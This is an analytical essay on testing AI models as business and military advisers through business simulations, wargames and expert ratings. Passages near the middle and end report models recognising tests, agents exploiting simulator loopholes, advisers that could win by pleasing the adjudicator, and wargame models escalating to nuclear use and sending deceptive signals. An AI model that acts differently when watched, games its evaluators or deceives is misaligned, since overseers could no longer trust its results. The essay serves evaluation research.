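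Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries, whatever the player does. The supercapacitor needs several years of steady investment before it sells well, and then its sales can grow very quickly. Players who ignore it usually end with a shrinking company, while those who invest in it too heavily and too soon run out of money. In the main version, the simulation also "fires" players who miss their sales forecasts badly or lose money for three years in a row.

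The same decisions always produce the same results in this simulation, so differences between runs come only from the players. This makes comparisons precise, but every run tests the players on the same market.

The composite score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Total revenue excludes the third measure to avoid counting it twice. Each measure is scaled from 0 for the worst run in the data to 1 for the best.

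The researchers compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's small o3-mini model, released in January 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But several more advanced models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average, although newer models had kept improving on graduate-level science questions. These advanced models typically made good profits from the old batteries and spent little on the new ones. GPT-5, for example, paused all research on the new technology because of its long lead times and poor fit with the market.

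### Poor strategy or a scoring choice?

The models were told to make the year's strategic decisions but weren't told what to maximise. A model that prioritised profit, as many shareholders would, was graded on a formula that gives two-thirds of the marks for growth. The choice of weights can decide which run wins. For example, with equal weights, a run that scored 1.0 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology would lose by 0.47 to 0.60 to a run that scored 0.6 for all three. If profit counted for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the first run would win by 0.68 to 0.60.

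The advanced models arguably still chose badly, because a company doesn't close after eight years, and one that has relied on a declining product will be worth less than one with a growing new business. Allen and McDonald also reran the test with an instruction to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the smaller models had without the instruction, so an unstated goal can't fully explain their results. But the smaller models did much worse with the new instruction, because they overspent on the new technology and got fired.

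The firing rule also affected the rankings. Without it, most of the pattern remained, but GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, came first and o3-mini dropped noticeably. Much of o3-mini's success in the main version had come from cautious pricing that kept it from being fired, and in many runs it had invested very little in the new technology. Its top score was therefore weak evidence of foresight about supercapacitors.

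Several advanced models of 2025 seem to have favoured current profit when left to choose their own goal, and some also seem to have managed the transition poorly when told to pursue it. The evidence for a general decline in strategic ability is much weaker. The researchers' results page, *BBB Benchmark*, still describes a "recent regression" by the latest models, but the newest runs in the published study date from December 2025, so they can't show whether the models of 2026 have the same weakness.

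Beating the average student is also far from superhuman competence. The students' average total profit was $62 million, with a standard error of $5.1 million. For 249 students, that implies a standard deviation of about $80 million (5.1 × √249), so many students must have done far better than the average. The conditions also differed. The students had been taking a course on this kind of disruption, which probably helped them, but they played in their own time and no grade depended on the result.

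### Simulated shops and start-ups

In the battery simulation, a program gives the model all the information, and the model returns 14 numbers a year. In newer benchmarks, the agent has to find the information itself and run the business day by day. In Business Arena, the agent buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses abroad, with products and prices taken from real listings on Alibaba.com. It has to discover what customers want, get permits for each country and adapt to tariff changes. In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days.

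| | Business Arena | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models and runs | 15 models, ten runs each | 16 models, three runs each |
| Starting money | $80,000 | $1 million |
| Best model | $188,488 (average of its runs) | $12.6 million (its best run) |
| Best strategy written by people | $436,195 | $15.8 million |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Pan and colleagues' test, more than doubling its money on average. But 51% of all runs lost money, and only four models never lost money. The weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, ended with $20,856 on average and paid $51,750 in fines for trading without permits. In one run, it charged the same price for each product in every country, despite having information that shipping and tariffs differed, and sold 98 of 142 orders below cost.

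Doing one part of the job well didn't guarantee success overall. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customer inquiries into sales, more than any other model, but finished in the middle of the field. Gemini 3.1 Pro converted only 57%.

All ten runs used the same simulated world, and a different set of products and tariff changes might favour different models. Pan and colleagues report that groups of five runs usually produce nearly the same ranking as the full ten. That check addresses randomness in the models' behaviour, but not whether the ranking would hold in a different simulated world.

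Chen and colleagues rank models by the best of three runs, which favors models whose results vary widely. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, but it went bankrupt in its other two runs, so its average was about $3.8 million. Only two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ended any run with more money than they started with. Results also depended on the software that connects the model to the simulated company. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with their developers' coding tools than with the researchers' own simple software.

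CEO-Bench and the battery simulation reward nearly opposite behaviour. In CEO-Bench, only the cash on the last day counts. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of customers even earlier. Both still finished in the top three because they had plenty of cash. In the battery simulation, a manager who ran down the company for cash would have lost most of the marks for growth. Which model is the better strategist depends on whether the owner wants cash by a fixed date or a business that lasts.

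Across the nine models that appear in both Business Arena and CEO-Bench, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.65. With so few models, the 95% range runs from roughly zero to 0.92. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well in both, which is some evidence of a general ability to run simulated businesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash came fourth of 15 in one but lost more than 90% of its money in the other.

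Neither study had people play its simulation. The reference strategies are computer programs, and the people who wrote them could study the simulator first. In CEO-Bench, the winning program used a simple strategy with fixed prices and a few target customer groups, and the researchers tried many settings and kept the one that earned the most. The gap between the models and these programs shows that the models could have earned more, but not whether a good human executive with no practice in the simulation would have done better than the models.

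A separate benchmark with almost the same name does not simulate profits. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to move money between a company's divisions after reading conflicting advice from four executives, then grades the plan with fixed rules. Five fairly small models each tried 13 scenarios once. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 83 on fragile situations and 39 on those with the most conflict, while Nemotron 9B averaged 63 and 86. With so few scenarios and no repeats, these differences may be mostly noise. The rules also reward plans that resemble what the designers consider sensible, and the benchmark does not simulate whether a plan makes the company succeed or fail.

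### Do good players become good executives?

A business game would be a more convincing test of strategists if people who did well in it went on to do well in business. Joseph Wolfe and Richard Roberts followed students for five years after they played a management game, and reported in 1986 that better players tended to have more successful careers. In 1993 they reported a similar link between students' careers and how their team-mates had judged them during a game. But a 1982 study by Dwight Norris and Charles Snyder found no clear relationship between game results and careers. The samples were small, and promotions depend on many things besides strategic skill.

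There is more evidence on assessment centres, where employers watch candidates do several exercises, which may include a management game. Barbara Gaugler and colleagues combined 50 studies in 1987 and found an average correlation of 0.37 with later measures of success at work. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who does better than average in the exercises has about a 62% chance of doing better than average at work. That correlation is useful to an employer with many candidates but far too weak to certify any one of them. It also reflects observers' judgments of the candidates, not just whether their simulated company made money.

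Even a strong correlation between game performance and career success among people might not hold for AI. Students who win a business game probably read carefully, reason well with numbers and work hard, and these qualities also help in a career. But a language model might win through fast, accurate arithmetic alone and still misjudge a Brazilian retailer. To find out whether game performance predicts the quality of an AI model's advice, researchers would have to let many models play the game, then randomly assign them to advise real firms and see whether the better players gave better advice.

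Skill doesn't always carry over even from one simulated task to another. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of organising an AI agent, such as letting several copies debate, on financial questions, mock consulting interviews and two business simulations. One simulation was the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a shop's stock arrives late, so players tend to order too much and then too little. Methods that scored well on the questions didn't reliably do well in the simulations. With one underlying model, an agent that looked up notes on useful ways of reasoning came second of nine in the consulting interviews and last in the Beer Game. With another model, the same method came first in the interviews and third in the Beer Game.

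### How a high score can mislead

An agent may earn money in a simulation by doing something that wouldn't work in a real market. In Vending-Bench, an earlier test in which AI runs a vending-machine business, another language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises, so explicit rules decide nearly everything in their own simulation. Rules can have loopholes too, and Pan and colleagues looked for them by comparing sensible policies with negligent ones and with attempts to exploit the rules. For example, setting prices to cover all costs earned $50,300 more than charging an extreme markup. The sensible policy won in all five areas they report in detail. This is a good check, but it covers only the shortcuts the designers thought of, and a more capable agent may find others.

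Another problem is that models may have been trained on material about the simulation. Back Bay Battery has been used in classrooms for years, and teaching notes about it are online. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched those notes. The researchers therefore changed the names of the company, its technologies and its customers before the test, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models gave useful advice when asked about the renamed simulation. The changes seem to have prevented simple recall, although a model given the full simulation could still recognise the underlying story of an old product and its replacement. A human executive would use such general knowledge too, and the researchers wanted to allow it.

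In CEO-Bench, a simple recipe tuned on the simulator beat every language model, which shows how much knowledge of a particular simulator can help. A developer could tune a model in the same way and raise its score without making it better at strategy, an example of Goodhart's law. Using new simulated worlds for each test, with different customers and costs, would make this harder.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models records of AI conversations, some from tests and others from ordinary use. For pairs with one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, and people did so about 92% of the time. A business simulation should be easier to spot than most tests, even if the names are changed, because the company is fictional and a day passes whenever the agent gives the command.

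An agent that knows the company isn't real might gamble everything on a long shot because nobody will lose a job if it fails. Or it might be unusually careful about permits because it expects someone to check. In either case, its decisions would be a poor guide to how it would advise a real firm. In half the runs, researchers could tell the agent that the company is real and see whether its decisions differ. But if they don't, either the agent treats real and simulated companies alike or it didn't believe the researchers.

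## Wargames and crisis simulations

In a business simulation, a computer can determine the outcome of every decision because the designer has fixed the list of possible decisions in advance. A government in a crisis can do things no designer thought of, such as secretly offering the enemy's generals a pension, so wargames usually have a person decide what each move brings about. Wargames can therefore test a much wider range of strategies than business simulations can, but their results depend on that person's judgment.

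### How a wargame runs

Suppose a defence ministry wants to prepare for a hostile neighbour blockading one of its islands. The designers write a scenario that sets out each side's forces, the geography and the events leading up to the crisis. One team, Blue, plays the ministry, and another, Red, plays the neighbour. Both teams choose their moves each turn, which may represent an hour or a month. An adjudicator works out the results and tells the players, who then plan the next turn.

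Suppose Blue sends a supply convoy through the blockade at night. Under rigid adjudication, written rules settle what happens. A table might give the convoy a 60% chance of getting through, so it succeeds if a 20-sided die shows 9 or higher. Under free adjudication, an experienced officer uses professional judgment to decide. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the result. Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale* that the Kriegsspiel of the 1820s used tables and dice, and that by the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgment because the rules were too slow.

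Rules treat every player alike, but they can't cover a move that their author didn't anticipate. An officer acting as umpire can rule on any move, though another officer might rule differently. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes games in which players can propose any move, and these always need somebody's judgment. One compromise is for everyone to write down the odds that a move succeeds, reveal them together and use the median. If five people say 20%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 90%, the move gets a 40% chance, and it would get the same chance if the highest estimate were 50%.

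### How much depends on the adjudicator

Epstein measured how far results change when only the adjudicator changes. It used 378 player actions from nine games about a real incident, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. The players followed a script, and the dice rolls stayed the same. For example, a convoy that needs at least a 9 gets through on a roll of 10, but the same roll fails if the adjudicator raises the target to 12.

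The adjudicators were a rulebook, an AI judge that could adjust the rulebook's number, an AI judge that set the number alone, and a panel of four AI judges. Epstein had the same judges rule on the same actions twice. Judges that started from the rulebook changed 3% to 6% of outcomes the second time, and judges working freely changed 14% to 16%. With 42 actions per game on average, a judge working freely would change about six outcomes in each game. Real players would react to every change, so a replayed game could soon diverge from the original.

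The panel disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes differed by only eight, so about 24 changes must have gone one way and 16 the other. Judged by the overall success rate alone, the two adjudicators would have seemed to nearly agree. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared.

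These figures measure consistency, and a rulebook can produce the same wrong ruling every time. Epstein makes no claim about which rulings were correct. The paper draws on the wargaming analyst Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator the dominant player because whoever decides the outcome of each move controls the world everyone else responds to. If a ministry compares two advisers in a wargame, part of the difference in their results may come from how well each one suits the adjudicator.

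### What people think a game can show

Robert Rubel, who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2006 essay, *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, that games can produce real knowledge, but that this knowledge depends on the game's assumptions and can't prove that a plan will work. A game may show players a relationship they had overlooked, for example that an island's only deep harbour lies within range of the opponent's missiles. They can then confirm it with a map and a ruler.

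In a 2020 review, the historian John Curry compared declassified British and American wargames with actual battles and found significant errors. Designers had applied one general model of combat to very different kinds of battle, built models on small samples of data and played down factors that are hard to quantify. Senior officers had too much influence. Playing a game again doesn't remove errors like these, as is also true of business simulations. Curry still considered wargames useful, as military users evidently do.

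A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, whose report Epstein quotes, warned of games that look sound but mislead the people who act on them. This is hard for participants to detect. Better records help because they let an outsider look for the ruling that went wrong. The NATO research group SAS-139 has worked on how analysts can capture and use data from wargames.

The usual defence of wargames is that they can find weaknesses without predicting anything. If a ministry simulates a blockade ten times and runs out of fuel in eight of them, it can check its fuel reserves without assuming that a real blockade would unfold the same way. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) says that the best designers treat a game as an expensive research project, and that its outcome may matter less than what happens during play.

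This defence is convincing, but it also undermines the use of wargames to test advisers. If game outcomes don't predict war outcomes, winning a game is weak evidence that the winner's strategy would have worked in a war.

### The war against Japan on a floor in Newport

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played out a war against Japan more than a hundred times. They moved model ships across a floor that represented the sea, and umpires calculated damage from tables of gun ranges, armour and hits. In many early games, the American fleet sailed straight across the Pacific to rescue the Philippines. It tended to arrive weakened and thousands of miles from a dry dock, and then had to fight a fresh enemy.

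By the mid-1930s, American planners had turned towards a slower advance, seizing islands along the way to use as bases. This is roughly what the United States did from 1943. The games weren't the only reason for the change, but officer after officer had to deal with the supply problem when playing them.

Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the Naval War College in Newport and commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said afterwards that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. This is weak evidence that wargames can predict events, although people often quote it for that purpose. Students at the college had fought the war in so many ways that almost any real event would have resembled something in one of the games, just as someone will probably get ten heads if 1,024 people each flip a coin ten times.

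The war also brought surprises that Nimitz didn't mention. Japan's Type 93 torpedo could travel about twenty miles, much farther than American officers thought possible, and it helped Japan win several night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942. The umpires' tables couldn't include a weapon that no American designer knew about. The games were most reliable on distance, fuel and repairs, which the umpires understood as well as anyone.

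### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined more than 13,000 participants with computer simulations. The Blue team played an American force testing new ideas about using superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red team, which played a state in the Persian Gulf.

Van Riper expected Blue, the American side, to intercept his electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle. As Blue's fleet gathered, he struck first with a large salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats. The attack sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

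The directors restored the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper said they then made Red expose its air defences and stopped it from firing at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command and complained that the rest of the exercise followed a script that guaranteed a Blue victory.

The directors had a reason to restart the exercise, since thousands of real troops were available for only a limited time and would have learned little if it had ended almost as soon as it began. The restart became misleading only when people treated what followed as evidence that the new ideas worked.

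It is less clear whether Van Riper deserved his first victory. Some defenders of the exercise argued that the simulation had placed the ships too close to shore and understated their defences, so he may have exploited a flaw in the software rather than a real weakness in the fleet. Nobody has fought that battle, so there is no real outcome to compare with the simulation, although the navy could test parts of it by firing missiles at a well-defended target ship. The computer's results and the directors' decisions led to opposite assessments of Van Riper as a strategist.

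### Language models as players

Researchers began using language models as wargame players a few years ago. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in the role of national leaders. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then asked OpenAI models of the time to simulate such teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions.

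Developers have long since replaced those models, but the comparison has the same limit with newer ones. It shows where a model differs from experts. An adviser better than the experts would have to differ from them somewhere, and the game doesn't show whether a particular difference is an improvement or a mistake.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the original action was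 told it was an accident.

No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the violence. Threats more often provoked further escalation than compliance. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report nuclear signalling in 95% of the games (20 of 21), while other commentators give the same figure for the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons.

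Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. The ranking depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. These percentages rest on very few games, since Claude must have played six of each kind and GPT-5.2 only four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still split Claude's eight wins this unevenly about 6% of the time.

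Every game also produced a winner. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments made concessions and neither used nuclear weapons, which most people count as a success for the advisers on both sides. Payne's win rates are therefore a poor guide to which model would help a president reach such a settlement. The study is more useful as a record of how the models reason and when they deceive, which is mainly how Payne presents it.

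### Small changes, opposite advice

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the opponent and the adjudicator. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its rival, Beta, couldn't retaliate. The first nine rounds were the same every time, and launching always guaranteed victory. Touchent asked for a decision 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead.

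When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was far ahead and would have won anyway, the rates were 40% and 0%. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate dropped from 53% to 13% in that situation, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

The language of the reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. When Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet's launch rate on the English prompt was 40% without a language instruction, 93% when it was told to do all its analysis in English, and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

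With the two sides level, Sonnet recommended a launch in 33 of its 60 English and Japanese runs and held back in the other 27. The situation was identical each time, so at least 27 of the 60 answers were wrong, whichever answer was correct. A ministry could check any adviser's consistency this way without knowing more than the adviser does.

Consistent advice can still be terrible. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and every situation, including the one where Alpha had already won. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win. It contained nothing about civilians. Launching was the best move in the game, but most people would call it mass murder in real life.

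*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) raises a similar question about instructions. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

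Panda and Reddie had blamed escalation on training data, which they say contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest the game's objectives may be responsible. They played each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, because it set no goals at first and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

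Researchers should be able to settle this dispute by playing all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. If one version led to nuclear use in 60% of games and another in 20%, about 18 games of each would be enough to distinguish them by the standards used earlier. All four versions would then take 72 games, which few human wargames could manage but AI players can easily run.

### The case for AI wargaming

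Advocates of AI wargaming start from its lower cost. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that wargames are expensive and opaque, and that AI tools would let academics and ordinary citizens run them too. Seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication, according to the college's journal War Room (2026). *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes how NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried out AI in every part of a wargame at once in November 2025.

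*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that played the opposing state in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Wolfe notes that most interest has been in AI as a decision aid, and asks whether it can behave like a realistic and coherent adversary. A good AI adversary would let the ministry practise whenever it liked. But a realistic adversary should make the mistakes a real government would make, while an adviser should avoid them, so success in one role is little evidence of success in the other.

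The same distinction weakens some of the sceptics' arguments. Cohen doubts that language models will ever play as people do, partly because they draw on more information than any expert and don't forget things or hold grudges. That is a reasonable objection to using them as stand-ins for human leaders, but hardly one to using them as advisers, because an adviser doesn't need to share a leader's limitations.

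Some people who expect a great deal from AI are still cautious about testing it in wargames. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) argued that language models were quickly approaching expert skill in strategic planning. A year later, its lead author, Glenn Matlin, argued in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use.

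Matlin thinks wargames can expose failures but can't make up the safety case on their own. When models both play and adjudicate, model-generated language determines both what a player attempts and what happens next. Matlin's list of failures includes escalation through adjudication, in which the rulings themselves escalate the crisis, and a failure of strategic imagination.

Treating a game as a stress test makes sense because a failure can be much more informative than a pass. Suppose 95% of good advisers and 80% of bad ones pass a test for gross errors, such as failing to plan for fuel. A ministry that starts out 50% confident that its adviser is good should be 54% confident after a pass and only 20% confident after a failure.

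### Choosing generals by simulation

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, which will use simulations to help select colonels and Navy captains for promotion to one-star rank. Promotion boards have judged these officers by their career records (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*). They will now also see how candidates handle a military problem under pressure. According to *Pentagon To Launch Battlefield-Style Evaluation For General Promotions Under Hegseth* (Scott, 2026), the aim is to screen officers on "their ability to fight, adapt, and win".

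Davis (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions*, summarises a report in The Hill that each military service will choose its own test format, with options including written exams, digital wargames and AI-enabled evaluations. Scores from different services may therefore measure quite different things.

Stuart Scheller, a former Marine officer, chairs the committee that leads the planning team, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. In a 2023 essay, which Vandergriff reprints in *Revamping the Military Promotion and Personnel System*, Scheller argued that promotion depends on a superior's opinion and so rewards officers for pleasing their boss. He wanted officers to compete in unscripted wargames and the winners to get preference for promotion.

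His complaint is plausible, but unless fixed rules settle everything, a wargame replaces the boss's opinion with an adjudicator's. A tournament would also be noisy. In a knockout with 32 officers, one with a 60% chance of winning each game would win the tournament only about 8% of the time.

The Pentagon says it wants promotion standards to be "objective, data-driven", but in June a spokesperson gave Stars and Stripes (2026) no details of how the new measure would work. In July, 15 members of Congress sent seven questions about who was designing the evaluation and who would approve it (Office of Rep. Cisneros, 2026). They did not ask whether officers who score well go on to command better, and the reported memos and announcements don't address this either.

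The closest evidence is the average correlation of 0.37 between assessment-centre results and later success at work. If the new evaluation does equally well, the military could confirm the correlation with about 44 officers promoted without regard to their scores. If it promoted only the top tenth of scorers, the new generals' scores would be so similar that the correlation among them would fall to about 0.16, and confirming it would take about 235 generals.

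A fair trial would give every candidate the test, seal the scores, promote people the existing way and compare the scores with performance years later. But few generals ever command in a large war. For the rest, the main record of performance would be ratings from superiors, the opinions Scheller wants to replace.

### A move the adjudicator can't recognise

If an officer playing Japan at Newport in the late 1930s had known about the Type 93 torpedo, the officer might have fired at American cruisers from fifteen miles away, at night. The umpire's tables gave no torpedo that range, so the umpire would have ruled that every one missed. The player who best understood the coming war would have lost the game because of that knowledge.

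The same thing can happen with any move whose value the adjudicator misjudges. Suppose the adjudicator in the blockade game thinks that the convoy has a 70% chance of ending the crisis and that a private offer to Red's president has a 20% chance, when the true figures are 40% and 80%. An ordinary adviser recommends the convoy and wins 70% of the games, while a superhuman adviser recommends the offer and wins 20%. After a hundred games, the ordinary adviser would clearly look better, although the superhuman adviser's advice would have worked twice as often in reality.

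A superhuman adviser optimising for a high score would work out what the adjudicator believed and recommend the convoy. A high score can therefore reflect an understanding of the adjudicator rather than of war. AI judges may make this worse. Earlier research that Epstein cites found that they favour their own text, and that the bias is stronger in judges that are better at recognising their own text.

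One reply is that people can recognise a good move they wouldn't have found themselves. An officer who would never have thought of motorcycle messengers can see at once why using them prevents radio interception. This works when the adviser can break its reasoning into steps that the adjudicator can check. It works less well when a step is a judgment, such as the claim that Red's president will back down if nobody finds out. The adjudicator then has to decide how far to trust the adviser, although the game was supposed to establish that.

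Wargame adjudicators can judge some moves by calculation instead of opinion. US Air Combat Command describes a wargame run on WarMatrix, a system that used physics-based models and repeatable adjudication. If an AI finds a way to refuel aircraft that no planner had thought of, adjudicators can use such a model to test whether it works, but not to determine whether an ally will let those aircraft land.

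Strong human opponents can supply some of the human behavior that physical models leave out. If experienced diplomats play Red and decide to back down, their decision doesn't depend on an umpire's theory of how people behave. An AI that kept beating the best human teams in such games would have shown that it can outthink them, at least when nobody's life is at stake. Van Riper outthought Blue, but his victory still depended on the simulation's estimate of what missiles do to ships.

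A ministry could also use several adjudicators with different views of war. An adviser that does well with hawks, doves and logistics officers is less likely to be exploiting one person's beliefs. This protects against errors that only some adjudicators make, but not against errors they all share, and an adviser better than every expert will be right about some things that all of them get wrong. For example, American naval officers of the 1930s disagreed about a great deal, but a panel of them would still have wrongly ruled that the torpedoes missed.

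## Judging the advice before its outcome is known

A board that reviews its adviser five years after building a factory in Brazil knows how the factory turned out, and this knowledge makes it a worse judge of the advice. It could instead grade the reasoning on the day the advice arrives, much as a wargame adjudicator rules on a move without knowing how the real war went. That grade would be only as good as the people or models who give it.

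### How results mislead judges

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a bypass operation that should give a man with chest pain five more years of life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. The students already knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so the result gave them no more information about the quality of the decision.

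Most of the students questioned afterwards agreed that results shouldn't count. Four said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between the two endings, and by 0.64 even among people who said that results shouldn't matter.

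In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students knew the counterfactual when they judged a man's decision to take a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 when told that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when told that it would have paid $300. So even if a board could see what staying out of Brazil would have brought, it would probably misuse the information.

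Knowing the result also changes what people think was foreseeable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Other groups read false endings, and these seemed more likely to them too. Across four stories, reporting an ending raised its apparent probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than did students who thought the Gurkhas had won.

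Replications of this paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no clear difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Blank, Musch and Pohl, in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 150 articles and chapters in the wider literature, and a 2004 meta-analysis put the average effect at about 0.39. The bias is probably real, but it may not be as strong everywhere as it was in the first experiments.

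A board can avoid both biases with little effort by writing down the advice, the reasons and the probabilities before it decides, and having a panel grade them before anyone knows the result. It is harder to establish whether the panel's grades measure the quality of the advice.

### When AI and experts agree

Several researchers have compared language models' ratings of strategies with experts' ratings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and concluded that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

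In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked language models and human experts which of two business models in the same industry was more likely to succeed. AI had written 60 of the business models, and another 60 came from a competition. Single answers from the language models were unreliable. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, the language models chose the same option between 29.9% and 80.9% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the language model at 29.9% was mostly choosing based on the order of the options.

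Pooling many answers worked much better. The combined ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' ratings in both studies. The business model with the highest combined rating was also the experts' top choice in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. Each industry had six business models, so guessing would match the experts' choice in fewer than two industries on average. The AI models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well be more consistent.

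But agreement with experts is an odd test for an adviser who is supposed to beat them. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the money raised. A model that ranked the projects perfectly would therefore have had a correlation of only 0.45 with that investor's ranking, while a model that copied the investor's ranking, mistakes included, would have had a correlation of 1.

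Two judges can also agree when neither can tell good advice from bad. Suppose experts and an AI both give higher ratings to plans written in confident language. If this preference explains two-thirds of the variance in each one's ratings and the rest is unrelated noise, their ratings will have a correlation of 0.67, even if confident language has nothing to do with success. Shared preferences are likely because language models learn from what experts write.

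### One strategy for every company

In 2026, the business researchers Romasanta, Thomas and Levina found signs of such a bias in 15,000 trials with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). Each trial offered two strategies, such as automating jobs or using technology to help the people who do them. The models usually favored the same strategy, although advice that fitted the company should have varied. They often kept to it when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

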